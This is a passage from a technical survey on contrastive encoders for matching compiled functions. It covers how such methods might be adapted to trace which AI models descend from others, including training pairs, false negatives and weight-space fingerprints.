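The size of the candidate pool strongly affects how good a method looks. In the *CEBin* comparison, all the methods had similar scores with only two candidates, and they separated as the pool grew. AUROC can also hide differences between methods. In *Binary Code Similarity Detection via Graph Contrastive Learning on Intermediate Representations* (Shang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the momentum-trained encoder, IRBinDiff, had an average AUROC of 0.946, and an older method, Gemini, had 0.931. When each query had one match and 100 unrelated candidates, Recall@1 was 0.686 for IRBinDiff and 0.591 for Gemini. An AUROC of 0.946 means that an unrelated function outscores the true match about 5% of the time, so among 100 unrelated functions, about five would on average rank above the match.

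CEBin searches large pools of functions with two models. The first, the momentum-trained encoder, embeds every function in the pool once, in advance, so that a search only has to compare vectors. This is fast, but the encoder processes each function separately, so the embedding can lose details that would decide a particular comparison. The second model takes the query and one candidate together and scores their similarity. Running it on millions of candidates would be too slow, so it scores only the 50 that the encoder ranks highest.

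The table shows Recall@1 in pools of 10,000. For the Trex test, the researchers used models trained on the Cisco dataset, which contains different libraries and lacks the compiler version used for Trex.

| Dataset | What differs between matching functions | Encoder alone | With pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryCorp | Optimisation level | 0.819 | 0.845 |
| Cisco | Processor, compiler and optimisation level | 0.706 | 0.946 |
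| Trex (unfamiliar) | Processor and optimisation level | 0.474 | 0.870 |

The second model helped most where the encoder was weakest. On Trex, the encoder usually ranked the right function in its top 50 but put it first less than half the time. The second model added only 2.1 seconds to a search through four million functions, which took 1.0 second with the encoder alone.

An owner who suspects a few hundred models could skip the first stage and compare the protected model with each one directly. An encoder is more useful for searching a whole model-hosting site, but the *CEBin* results suggest using it to produce a shortlist and making the final ranking with a closer comparison.

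Wang and colleagues then searched for copies of functions with 187 known security flaws, in pools that often held more than 100,000 functions. On average, CEBin found about 85% of the vulnerable copies (the paper gives both 85.46% and 86.46%), while two older methods found 16% to 17%. Some of its errors involved nearly identical functions, such as wrongly matching a memory-handling function in the OpenSSL library to a version that makes three fewer function calls. CEBin also can't detect whether a matching function has already received a security fix.

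### Whether momentum encoders still lead

In their own papers' tests, IRBinDiff and a similar encoder called GraphMoco also outperformed most of their rivals. Both represent a function as a graph in which possible jumps link blocks of instructions. IRBinDiff first translates the machine code into LLVM-IR, a notation between source code and machine code that looks much the same whatever the processor. It used a queue of 8,192 embeddings and achieved an average Recall@1 of 0.686, compared with 0.594 for the best earlier method that could handle all the tasks.

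The main contribution of *GraphMoco* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is a way to prevent the batch shortcut in graph networks. MoCo prevented this shortcut by shuffling photographs, but graph networks usually merge all the graphs in a batch into one large graph before encoding them, and the original shuffling then stopped working. The loss fell quickly while accuracy on new functions got worse. GraphMoco instead shuffles the functions earlier, while assembling the batch. With a queue of 5,120 embeddings and a single GPU, it reached a Recall@1 of 0.55 on its hardest task in pools of about 100 functions, compared with 0.45 for the best competing method. The paper's text gives the score as 0.51, which would still put GraphMoco ahead.

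It is hard to say how much of this success came from momentum contrast. Shang and colleagues credit it for IRBinDiff's strong search results, but their test without it also removed the graph network, so either change could have caused average Recall@1 to fall to 0.440. The *CEBin* experiments show that a longer queue helps, up to a point, but they don't compare a momentum encoder with another way of supplying as many negatives.

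An independent comparison of CEBin, GraphMoco and IRBinDiff would help, but the largest recent comparison of binary function similarity tools left them out. *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine other tools on more than seven million functions compiled in 320 different ways.

HermesSim and DeJina clearly outperformed the other tools. HermesSim turns each function into a graph of the dependencies between its operations. DeJina, which the researchers built as a baseline, converts machine code back into something like source code and gives it to a general-purpose code encoder that they had fine-tuned. In pools of 10,000 functions that could differ in every compilation setting, Recall@1 was 0.900 for DeJina and 0.885 for HermesSim. The next best tool, GMN, reached 0.450. With pools of 100,000, the scores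 fell to 0.844, 0.830 and 0.326 respectively.

Shi and colleagues attribute these two tools' lead to representations that remove most of the differences between processors. This fits the earlier finding that graphs outperform text regardless of the contrastive method. Both tools were trained on ready-made sets with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. The study mentions no queue or momentum encoder in either tool, so a large queue is evidently not the only way to get good results.

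CEBin can be roughly compared with HermesSim and DeJina because both studies tested an older tool, jTrans, on functions that differed in optimisation level. jTrans's Recall@1 was 0.571 in one study and 0.569 in the other, so the two tests may have been about equally hard. HermesSim reached 0.946 and DeJina 0.958, well above CEBin's 0.845. But the studies used different functions and training data, and CEBin scored 0.963 on the same kind of task in the Cisco dataset, so these numbers don't show which tool is better.

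Inlining, in which the compiler copies the body of one function into another that calls it, still caused errors in the leading tools. In a test on functions compiled at different optimisation levels, more than 80% of the failures of HermesSim and DeJina involved pairs in which the compiler had inlined different functions into each version. In those pairs, the unshared inlined code made up on average more than 70% of the function's length. Both tools worked well when there was less of it. A merged AI model poses a similar difficulty because it also combines material from several sources.

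Performance was also worse on real products. The researchers searched 3.7 million functions from the built-in software of devices such as routers for copies of 54 vulnerable functions. Of HermesSim's top 25 results for each query, 56% were true copies, and these made up 68% of all the copies. DeJina's figures were almost the same. Combining the two rankings raised the share of results that were true copies to 64% and the share of copies found to 76%, because the tools tended to fail on different functions. In a separate test on functions the researchers had compiled themselves, adding a third tool to a successful pair made the results worse.

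The researchers also tried using a fixed similarity threshold to decide which functions were copies, but even with the best threshold for each tool, this worked less well than taking the 25 most similar functions. An owner who has to decide whether one particular model is a copy would still need a threshold, because a ranking doesn't give a yes-or-no answer. Even when a match was correct, the copied function was not always vulnerable. Of 500 confirmed copies the researchers inspected, only 56% were vulnerable, since others had received a fix or came from a version without the flaw.

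More recently, Valenzuela and Kinder (2026), in *Pretraining on Call Graphs*, improved existing function embeddings by adding information about the functions each one calls. They used the InfoNCE loss with batches of 8,192 pairs on modern GPUs and took all the negatives from the batch, which gave them as many negatives as CEBin's queue without storing old embeddings. Such large batches were possible partly because the network they trained was small and used precomputed embeddings. In a pool of 1,999 candidates, their best network raised Recall@1 from 0.758 to 0.867 for embeddings from the CLAP model and from 0.579 to 0.817 for those from jTrans.

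Valenzuela and Kinder found that the improved embeddings did worse than the originals on two other tasks, predicting functions' names and identifying the optimisation level. The second result makes sense, because training an encoder to match functions across optimisation levels rewards it for discarding signs of the level. An encoder trained to match fine-tuned and quantised copies to their source might likewise be poor at identifying how a copy was altered.

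There is no good evidence either way on whether momentum encoders are still the best method for matching compiled code. CEBin is still strong evidence that using many negatives helps when the pool is large. A queue is one way to supply them, and the choice of representation seems to matter at least as much.

### What a compiler provides

All of these methods depend on altered versions that are easy to produce in large numbers. Jain and colleagues could transform 300 functions per second on one processor core. For one of their tests, Sun and colleagues had more than 2.4 million compiled versions of 70,000 functions, or over 30 versions of each. Compilers also preserve what a program does, so the two versions in a positive pair are equivalent by design and don't need to be checked.

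Nothing comparable exists for fine-tuning an AI model. Each fine-tuned copy of a large model takes far more computing time than a compiled function, and the purpose of fine-tuning is to change what the model does. An investigator who knows that one model came from another still doesn't know which of its traits have survived. There are also far fewer originals to learn from, with only 65 models in the LeafBench benchmark compared with 1.8 million different functions in ContraCode.

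## Building training pairs from models of unknown ancestry

No published detector of derived models appears to use a momentum encoder. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes most existing methods as trained classifiers, searches that return only the most similar candidate, or pairwise tests with thresholds set by experiment.

Some systems have part of what such a detector would need. *LLMmap* (2024) trains an encoder to recognise language models from their answers, using matching and non-matching pairs but no momentum encoder or queue. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) needs little more than one protected model and snapshots from its training, but it trains on yes-or-no labels. *DiffusionPrint* (Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses a momentum encoder and a queue of 65,536 embeddings, but it is built to find the parts of an image that an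 AI model has filled in.

### A proposed training procedure

The following procedure combines these parts with the original MoCo. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

1. The investigator collects several hundred public models and records which file each one came from. Identical files count as one model. Nobody records which models descend from which.
2. The investigator chooses what the encoder will read, such as a numerical summary of a model's weights or its answers to a fixed set of questions.
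3. Training runs as in MoCo, with two views of the same model as each positive pair.
4. Each key in the queue carries a tag for the model it came from. The program skips keys from the query's own model and any that a filter marks as likely relatives.
5. The investigator tests the encoder on whole families that it never saw in training. If a test model had a sibling in the training pool, the score could be too high.

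After training, the investigator embeds the protected model and the suspect model and computes their cosine similarity.

Unknown ancestry does not affect the positive pairs, because both views in a pair come from the same model. However, some of the models in the queue will be relatives of the query and will be wrongly treated as negatives.

### What could serve as a positive pair

The table lists possible positives, roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. The last column gives the strictest of the three meanings of "without labelled pairs" that each option satisfies.

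| Positive pair | Realism | Cost | Strictest meaning satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model and a rearranged copy with identical outputs | Low, except for deliberate disguise | Almost none | No owner-made derivatives |
| Two disjoint sets of answers from one model | Low | A few queries | No owner-made derivatives |
| A model and a noisy, quantised or pruned copy | High for compression only | Low | No known real-world parent–child pairs |
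| Two checkpoints from one training run | Moderate | None if the developer saved them | No owner-made derivatives, for the owner's own run |
| A model and a short owner-made fine-tune | High for light fine-tuning | One short training run | No known real-world parent–child pairs |
| A model and an owner-made distilled student | High for distillation | Usually the highest | No known real-world parent–child pairs |

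Rearranged copies use exact symmetries, which are ways of reordering or rotating a network's weights without changing its outputs. These copies are useful only for training an encoder that takes weights as input, because one that takes answers would receive two identical views and learn nothing from them.

Noise, quantisation and pruning take little enough computation to apply to every model in the pool. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which tests ways of detecting descent on small networks of known ancestry, uses random noise, 30% pruning and 8-bit quantisation to make some of its derived models. Varying the strength of the alteration can also make the pairs harder or easier. In *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026), a study of image encoders, the similarity between an original and its altered copy followed the strength of each alteration in perfect rank order. But the results on compiled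 code suggest that training an encoder on one kind of alteration doesn't help it recognise another, so these copies can't replace fine-tuned ones.

Short fine-tunes are more realistic, but they may be too easy for an encoder that takes weights as input. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the direction of a base model's weights, treated as one long vector, barely changes under ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Even an untrained encoder would find such a pair similar, and the loss would be close to zero. Heavier training would give the encoder more to learn from but takes much more compute. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) tests derivatives of Llama-2-7B that developers had trained on 5 million to 500 billion further tokens. An owner making dozens of copies would have enough compute only for the low end of that range.

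Whether a distilled student should be a positive depends on what the encoder reads. *Training Leaves Traces* counts distilled students as negatives, and they make up 6 of the 22 unrelated pairs in one of its benchmarks. That is reasonable for a test of inherited weights. But if the encoder reads answers and the owner wants to find distilled copies, counting students as negatives would train the encoder to miss them.

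Pairing two sets of answers is the only option in the table that works for a model behind an online service, and LLMmap has already used it. LLMmap sends a model eight questions and passes the questions and answers through a pre-trained text encoder. A small network then combines the results into one embedding of 384 numbers. Each positive pair is two sets of answers from the same model under different settings, such as different system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model). The researchers wrote or collected 60 system prompts so that the encoder would learn to ignore them.

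This teaches the encoder to recognise a particular model, which is different from recognising its descendants. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used the released LLMmap encoder to rank possible parents for 22 suspect models. The encoder ranked the true parent first for 5 of them and in the top three for 11, with an AUROC of about 0.70. These results aren't surprising, because LLMmap's training pushed apart the embeddings of any two different versions, even related ones. Some of a model's most distinctive behaviours may also come from its latest fine-tuning, and its parent wouldn't share them.

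A sensible mixture would therefore use answer sets or compressed copies for every model in the pool and add fine-tuned copies for as many models as the budget allows. The encoder would probably learn about ancestry mostly from the fine-tuned copies. This mixture would satisfy the second meaning of "without labelled pairs" but not the third.

### Learning from checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model that its developer saves partway through training. In LiteGuard's main experiments, the only positive examples were the protected model and its checkpoints, and the only negative examples were one independently trained model and its checkpoints.

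LiteGuard learns 100 artificial inputs for each protected model. Each input has its own small verifier, which takes the suspect model's output and produces a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the input and the verifier together so that the protected model's checkpoints score near 1 and those of the independent model score near 0. LiteGuard then uses the average of the 100 scores to decide whether the suspect model is derived from the protected one.

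Yang and colleagues tested this on five kinds of small network. For each kind, they used the protected model, 90 altered copies of it and 100 independent models. Only the protected model had served as a training example. The table gives the AUROC for all alterations together and for three of the six kinds of alteration.

| Task | All | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.936 | 0.955 | 0.996 | 0.786 |
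| Predicting a protein property | 0.902 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.534 |
| Generating housing data | 0.977 | 0.927 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Predicting molecular properties | 0.803 | 0.984 | 0.834 | 0.645 |
| Generating weather sequences | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.991 |

The detector trained on checkpoints worked well on pruned and fine-tuned copies, although it had seen neither in training. For distilled models, its performance ranged from near chance to near perfect across tasks. The two tasks with the best results involve generating data, so perhaps their richer outputs let a student learn more of the teacher's behavior, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

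In runs of 120 passes through the data, results were best when the selected checkpoints started somewhere between passes 35 and 85. Very early checkpoints behave almost at random, and very late ones are nearly identical to the finished model. Saving a checkpoint every 6 passes worked better than saving one every 30, but saving one every 2 added little further improvement.

Using more models also raised AUROC on molecular properties, from 0.803 with one trained model on each side to 0.944 with five. Checkpoints reduce the need for additional models but don't remove it.

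The proposed encoder could borrow this idea by pairing two checkpoints from one training run, but many developers publish only the finished model. Where public checkpoints exist, the investigator has to trust the developer's statement that they come from one run, which amounts to a real-world label. LiteGuard has a narrower purpose than the proposed encoder. It has to learn new inputs and verifiers for every protected model, and its networks were far smaller than a modern language model.

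### Relatives among the negatives

If a tenth of the pool belongs to one family, a queue of 4,096 keys will hold about 410 relatives of any query from that family. These relatives are false negatives, and the loss will push the query away from all of them.

Real pools may contain more relatives. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) fingerprinted language models by the probabilities of single-token answers. Among the 163 models with at least one family member in the collection, a random guess at a model's family would be right 18.4% of the time. At that rate, the same queue would hold about 750 relatives of a typical query. This is only a rough guide to descent, because the collection's families include product lines such as GPT and Mistral, and 17 unrelated models share the label "other".

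A low temperature makes the problem much worse. Suppose the encoder has begun to work, so that relatives have a similarity of 0.7 to the query and unrelated models 0.1, and relatives fill a tenth of the queue. At MoCo's original temperature of 0.07, relatives would supply 99.8% of the total push from the negatives. Their share would be 69% at a temperature of 0.2 and 17% at 1. The loss would therefore push relatives apart more strongly as the encoder got better at grouping them.

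**Masking by model.** The simplest remedy is to skip keys from the query's own model, which requires only the model tag on each key. With 600 models and a queue of 65,536, the queue holds about 109 keys from each model. The 109 from the query's own model are the most harmful negatives because they come from the same model as the positive key. But if the query's model belongs to a family of 60, the queue holds about 6,550 keys from that family, and masking by model removes less than 2% of them.

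Shortening the queue reduces the number of relatives in it but not their share. If a family makes up a tenth of the pool, even a random sample of 64 keys has only about a 0.1% chance of containing none of its members. A short queue may still be the right choice because the pool is small. More negatives helped on photographs, where SimCLR did best with 4,096 according to *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021), but those collections were much larger than a pool of 600 models. Beyond about 600 keys, a longer queue mostly adds further views of the same models, and these grow stale. Limiting the queue to roughly that length would probably lose little.

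A training-free fingerprint could mark likely relatives before training begins. *modelDNA* cites earlier work that compared how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and found correlations above 0.9 for derived pairs and roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Skipping every key whose correlation with the query is above, say, 0.8 should remove many relatives without any labels. Relatives that the fingerprint misses would stay in the queue as false negatives, and the encoder would be trained to treat them as unrelated. These would include undocumented merges and distilled models, since *modelDNA* notes that methods for reconstructing family trees from weights still fail on both.

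A filter can also remove too many models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that fingerprints based on a model's internal representations may give unrelated models high similarity. A filter using those fingerprints would discard the unrelated lookalikes that are most useful for training the encoder. Filtering by answers has the same weakness. In *One Token Is Enough*, a model's nearest neighbour belonged to its family 59.5% of the time, so dropping each query's nearest neighbour would discard a model from another family about two times in five. Dropping whole clusters would be worse, because automatic clustering matched the documented families hardly better than chance, with a score of 0.023 where 1 is perfect.

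**Choosing negatives by category.** DiffusionPrint avoids some false negatives by never treating two generated patches as negatives for each other. When a modern image generator fills in part of a photograph, it also slightly alters the rest. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos wanted an encoder that could separate generated patches from authentic ones that had only passed through the generator. They tagged every key as generated or authentic and used the 512 most similar keys from the other category as each query's negatives.

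A simple classifier trained on DiffusionPrint's embeddings was right 86.35% of the time, compared with 75.21% for ordinary MoCo with the same network. The researchers attribute the improvement to how they made positive pairs, for example by matching a generated patch with the same spot after the same generator had repainted it. They didn't test the category rule separately. Accuracy stayed between 84.95% and 86.35% as the number of hard negatives varied from 64 to 1,024.

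For AI models, one category could be the protected model and its owner-made derivatives, and the other could be models known to be unrelated to it. This would eliminate false negatives as long as the second category was correct. It would also produce a detector for one protected model instead of a general encoder, because the training would not teach the encoder to separate the unrelated models from one another.

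### How many families the pool needs

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, offer a way to estimate the damage from false negatives. They compare a self-supervised loss with a version that uses labels only to exclude negatives from the query's own class. Their classes are kinds of object in photographs, which would correspond to families in a pool of models.

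The self-supervised loss is never lower than the other one. For C classes of equal size, they prove that the gap is at most

log(1 + e² / (C − 1))

The two losses differ only in the same-class terms, and there is one of those for every C − 1 terms from other classes. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so one term can be at most e² (about 7.4) times as large as another. When classes differ in size, the largest class limits how far the two losses can differ. For example, a pool whose largest family holds a tenth of the models has the same limit as a pool of ten equal families.

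This formula has no temperature, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. With a temperature τ, e² becomes e^(2/τ) by the same argument. The table shows the resulting limits.

| Number of equal families | Limit at τ = 1 | Limit at τ = 0.2 | Limit at τ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.91 | 8.4 | 27.0 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 7.8 | 26.4 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 5.4 | 24.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 21.7 |

The limit on the gap is too loose to be useful at MoCo's original temperature. Even with 1,000 families, the limit is about 22, while the loss for a query with 65,536 equally similar negatives is about 11. The actual gap may be small, but this proof doesn't establish that.

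Small losses don't guarantee good embeddings either. The researchers trained encoders with each loss and classified photographs by the nearest class average. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, accuracy was 85.3% with the self-supervised loss and 95.7% with the loss that excludes same-class negatives. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 57.3% and 70.8%. The upper bound on the gap between the losses was smaller for CIFAR-100, at 0.07, but the gap in accuracy was larger.

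In a follow-up, *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) measured smaller gains of 6.1 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and only 0.2 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. When they started both encoders from the same weights and trained them on the same batches, the embeddings were more alike with more classes and higher temperatures. The researchers concede that their formal guarantees can become uninformative after the first few passes of large-scale training, so the experiments are better evidence than the proofs.

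The labels in both papers were correct, so these gains show what a perfect filter could achieve on photographs. They suggest that false negatives harm training without ruining it, and that the number of families in a pool matters more than the number of models. Another thousand fine-tunes of Llama would only add to the largest family. Independently trained base models would help, but the usual test collections have few. For example, *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tests its method on 76 derived models from only six bases. A temperature well above 0.07 also seems wise, although it would weaken the effect of useful hard negatives as well as false ones.

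### Shortcuts and the negatives that block them

An encoder could lower its training loss by detecting a model's architecture, tokenizer or size instead of its ancestry. If the pool were spread evenly over 20 architectures and the queue held 4,096 keys, an encoder that recognised only the architecture could rule out all but about 205 of the negatives, and its loss would fall from 8.3 to 5.3. It would also classify any two models with the same architecture as related.

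Existing similarity measures already tend to group models by broad family or architecture. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* separated image encoders of the same broad family from unrelated ones with an AUROC of 0.92, and presents its method as a way to identify a model's general type, not its exact parent. Among audio encoders, the same measure grouped models by architecture with an AUROC of 0.917.

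Training data can mislead a detector too. *Transformers Are Born Biased* took two base models with different random starting weights and trained both further on the same new text. A sound method should match each resulting model to its own base. The existing methods it compared mostly matched models by how similar their training text was, and they could miss a true descendant that had been further trained on a very different subject.

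A model's answers about its identity are also an unreliable clue to its ancestry. LLMmap's most effective question about identity was "Who created you?", but SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct and openchat_3.5 both wrongly named OpenAI, which the researchers attribute to training on other models' outputs. A new system prompt can also change the answer. An encoder that relied on names would be easy to fool, and it might confuse a distilled student with a fine-tuned copy.

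As in the plagiarism experiments on program code, the remedy is to choose negatives that have the same misleading feature as the query but a different ancestry.

| Shortcut | Negatives that block it |
|---|---|
| Architecture or size | Models of the same design and size, trained from different random weights |
| Tokenizer | Independent models that use the same tokenizer |
| Subject of the training data | Unrelated models fine-tuned on the same data as the positive |
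| Stated name or answer format | Unrelated models queried with the same system prompts on the same server |
| Marks of compression | Unrelated models quantised or pruned in the same way |

If an owner alters only the protected model, for example by quantising it, every quantised model in training will be a positive, and the encoder may learn to detect quantisation rather than shared ancestry. Applying the same alterations to the whole pool prevents this and takes little extra work.

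These are also the comparisons that matter in a dispute. *DeepCore* (2024) points out that lawful models with similar architectures or training data make stolen ones harder to identify. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a small classifier deciding which of two models wrote a text was right only 61% of the time for Qwen's 8B and 14B models with all its hand-designed features, and 62% with a learned embedding. The learned embedding reached 99% for two versions of Mistral Small. Models as close as the two Qwens would dominate the loss at a low temperature. Such pairs are among the best negatives available if the models are independent, but among the worst if one helped to train the other, and outsiders may not know which is true.

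Matched negatives are easy to make only for small models. For one of its benchmarks, *Training Leaves Traces* trained eight language models of about 30 million parameters each. Nobody will train a second frontier model from scratch just to serve as a negative, so owners of large models have to use independent models released by other developers. *A Behavioral Fingerprint* found eight language models of similar architecture and size but separate origin. Its fingerprint, which compares the internal activity linked to refusing a request, gave them an average similarity below 0.01. At least one fixed formula can already separate such models, so a trained encoder would have to match it to be worth training.

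## Matching models by their weights

An investigator who has both models' weight files can compare them without running either model. The simplest method treats each model's weights as one long vector and computes the cosine similarity. This works very well for ordinary derived models. In *Training Leaves Traces*, it separated 21 related pairs of small language models from 24 unrelated pairs without error. But anyone who wants to hide a copy can easily defeat it by rearranging the network without changing its outputs.

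### Why identical networks can have different weights

The table shows a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, before and after its hidden units swap places. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two hidden values.

| | Original | Hidden units swapped |
|---|---|---|
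| Incoming weights of hidden unit 1 | (1, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Incoming weights of hidden unit 2 | (2, −2) | (1, 2) |
| Output weights | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Hidden values for the input (3, 1) | 5 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
| Output | 2 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 14 | 1 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 14 |

The outputs match for every input because the swap moves each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. But the two sets of six weights, written as vectors, have a cosine similarity of exactly 0, so by that measure the networks are unrelated.

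The same holds for any number of hidden units. If W₁ and b₁ are the incoming weights and constants, W₂ the outgoing weights, σ the function applied to each unit and P a matrix that reorders the units, then

W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) = (W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x + Pb₁)

A layer with N hidden units has N! equivalent orderings. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units in the feed-forward part of each layer, so the number of orderings for one layer has almost 40,000 digits. In some networks, including the small one above, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged.

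Fine-tuning doesn't reorder a model's hidden units, so the problem arises mainly when someone shuffles them to disguise a copy. In *Training Leaves Traces*, shuffling the hidden units of Llama-2-7B-chat lowered its cosine similarity to the base model by 0.993, to at most 0.007. OpenLLaMA, which has the same architecture but was trained separately, scored 0.089, so the shuffled derivative looked less related to the base model than an independent model did.

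### Contrastive learning on weights

In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) trained an encoder on the weights of small networks, using reordered copies of those weights as positive pairs.

1. They trained a population of networks and wrote out each network's weights as a vector.
2. For each network in a batch of 500, the program made two views by reordering the hidden units. Half the time it also set a random stretch of the vector to zero.
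3. The encoder took in the weights one neuron at a time and compressed them into an embedding.
4. Training minimised a weighted sum of a contrastive loss and a reconstruction loss, which measured how well a decoder could rebuild the weights from the embedding.

All the negatives came from the same batch, so the method had no queue and no momentum encoder. The smallest networks had 100 parameters and classified tiny pictures of Tetris shapes. The largest had 4,970 and classified images from ordinary datasets.

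On the Tetris networks, the reordered copies made the decoder much better at rebuilding the weights of unseen networks. Its R², the share of variation that a prediction explains, was 0.49 with no alterations, 0.73 with reordering, and 0.84 with reordering and erasing. Random noise was less useful, and adding it to the other two brought no further gain.

The contrastive loss also made the embeddings more useful than the reconstruction loss did. When the researchers used the embeddings to predict each network's test accuracy, R² was 0.91 with the contrastive loss alone, 0.69 with reconstruction alone and 0.90 with both.

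On the larger networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, a simple classifier identified the method used to set the random starting weights 94.6% of the time from the raw weights, but only 80.6% from the embeddings. Starting weights distinguish one family from another, so an encoder that discards traces of them may lose evidence useful for provenance. Schürholt and colleagues attribute the raw weights' advantage to the lack of variety in that population, where every network used the same random seed. The loss might therefore be smaller in a more varied population.

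This design does not scale, because the encoder takes in a whole network at once. The largest encoder had 65 million parameters, about 13,000 times as many as the networks it encoded. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) avoids this problem with SANE, a method that processes a network in pieces. SANE cuts the rows of each weight matrix into tokens of equal length and labels each token with its layer and position. During training, the encoder receives only a window of consecutive tokens, which covers about 1% of a large network.

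SANE also handles reordering differently. Before training, it rearranges every network's hidden units to match a single reference network as closely as possible. One view is a window from this aligned version, and the other comes from a reordered version. To embed a whole network after training, SANE encodes all the network's windows and averages the token embeddings.

The largest networks in these experiments were ResNet-18s, image classifiers with about 12 million parameters. The researchers used 140 of them for each of three image datasets. The table shows how well the two methods' embeddings predicted the networks' test accuracy, compared with simple statistics of the weights, such as each layer's mean and variance.

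| Method | Networks | Parameters per network | R² from embeddings | R² from simple statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-representations | Digit classifiers (MNIST) | 4,970 | 0.949 | 0.815 |
| Hyper-representations | Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-10) | 4,970 | 0.927 | 0.829 |
| SANE | House-number classifiers (SVHN) | about 2,500 | 0.991 | 0.985 |
| SANE | Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-10) | about 12,000 | 0.885 | 0.965 |
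| SANE | ResNet-18s (Tiny-ImageNet) | about 12 million | 0.795 | 0.802 |

The earlier method clearly outperformed the statistics, but SANE roughly matched them on ResNet-18s and did worse on one group of small networks. SANE's main advance was generating weights for new networks, which earlier methods could not do at that size.

Both studies mainly predicted properties such as accuracy and the number of passes through the training data. Neither study's main experiments tested whether a network's embedding lies close to that of a fine-tuned copy. The results show that contrastive learning can extract information from weights, but not whether that information includes ancestry.

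The networks were also tiny compared with current models. Kimi K2.5 is about 87,000 times the size of a ResNet-18. SANE turned each ResNet-18 into roughly 50,000 tokens, and at the same token length Kimi K2.5 would need more than 4 billion. All 140 ResNet-18s in one population have about 1.7 billion weights in total, far fewer than a single 7-billion-parameter language model. Training on windows of tokens limits the memory needed, but it would still require collecting and processing hundreds of large models.

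### Which differences should an encoder ignore?

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, doubt that researchers know enough to design good alterations for weights. An alteration teaches an encoder to ignore a difference, and they argue that the field is still identifying which differences matter. Reordering is the best-studied of these differences, and they identified the starting weights as another.

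To show this, they trained two groups of 500 small image classifiers, each on a random 25 of the same 50 classes. The networks in one group started from a single model trained for one pass over other data. Those in the other group each started from different random weights. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from a network's weights which classes it had learned. It was right 84.4% of the time for networks with a common start and 50.2% of the time for the others. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

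Mixing families in the training data lowered accuracy. With 350 training examples from one family, accuracy on that family was again 84.4%. Adding 350 networks from a second family lowered it to 75.2%, and with four families it was 72.4%. The researchers therefore built ProbeX, which trains a separate predictor for each family.

A model's starting weights influence its final weights. This makes it harder to predict the training data, but it is the evidence needed to identify derived models, and it can be easy to detect. To assign models to the right predictor, Horwitz and colleagues grouped them by the straight-line distance between the weights of a single layer. This sorted the models into families perfectly, even though three of the families shared an architecture, so an encoder would have added nothing. The method could process 10,000 models in under five minutes. The test was easy, however,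 because nobody had tried to disguise the models, and the image classifiers among them had been through at most nine passes of fine-tuning.

### Fixed formulas that survive rearrangement

A formula can be designed to ignore reordering exactly. In the two-neuron network, multiplying the output weights by the matrix of incoming weights gives

2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (2, −2) = (4, 2)

After the swap, the calculation becomes 1 × (2, −2) + 2 × (1, 2), which is also (4, 2). Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the result either.

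HuRef, an early fingerprint for language models, relies on the same principle. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* describes how HuRef combines attention and feed-forward weights into terms that reordering cannot change, then converts them into an image that people can compare by eye. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested HuRef on public language models and found similarities of at least 0.996 for 20 pairs of a base model and its derivative, and at most 0.385 for 27 pairs from separate developers.

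The centred residual signature in *Training Leaves Traces* also uses a product of weights. Language models consist largely of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. A block's input and output therefore have the same length, d, and the product of its outgoing and incoming weights, M = W_out W_in, is a square matrix. Training tends to give M a component that resembles the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because unrelated models share this tendency, the method subtracts it:

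R = M − (tr(M) / d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries. Writing R as a vector and scaling it to length 1 gives the block's signature, φ. For models A and B with L blocks each, the score is the average similarity of matching blocks:

score(A, B) = (1/L) Σ φᴬ(ℓ) · φᴮ(π(ℓ))

The function π pairs each block of A with a block of B to maximize the total similarity. Removing the shared component lowered the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

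Chen and colleagues' spectral trace discards much more information. It reduces each weight matrix W to its overall size,

t(W) = √(Σ σᵢ²)

where the σᵢ are the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. The result equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Calculating it for every layer gives a profile of how size varies with depth. The method correlates the two models' profiles for each of seven kinds of weight matrix and averages the correlations. If one model has fewer layers, interpolation stretches its profile to fit.

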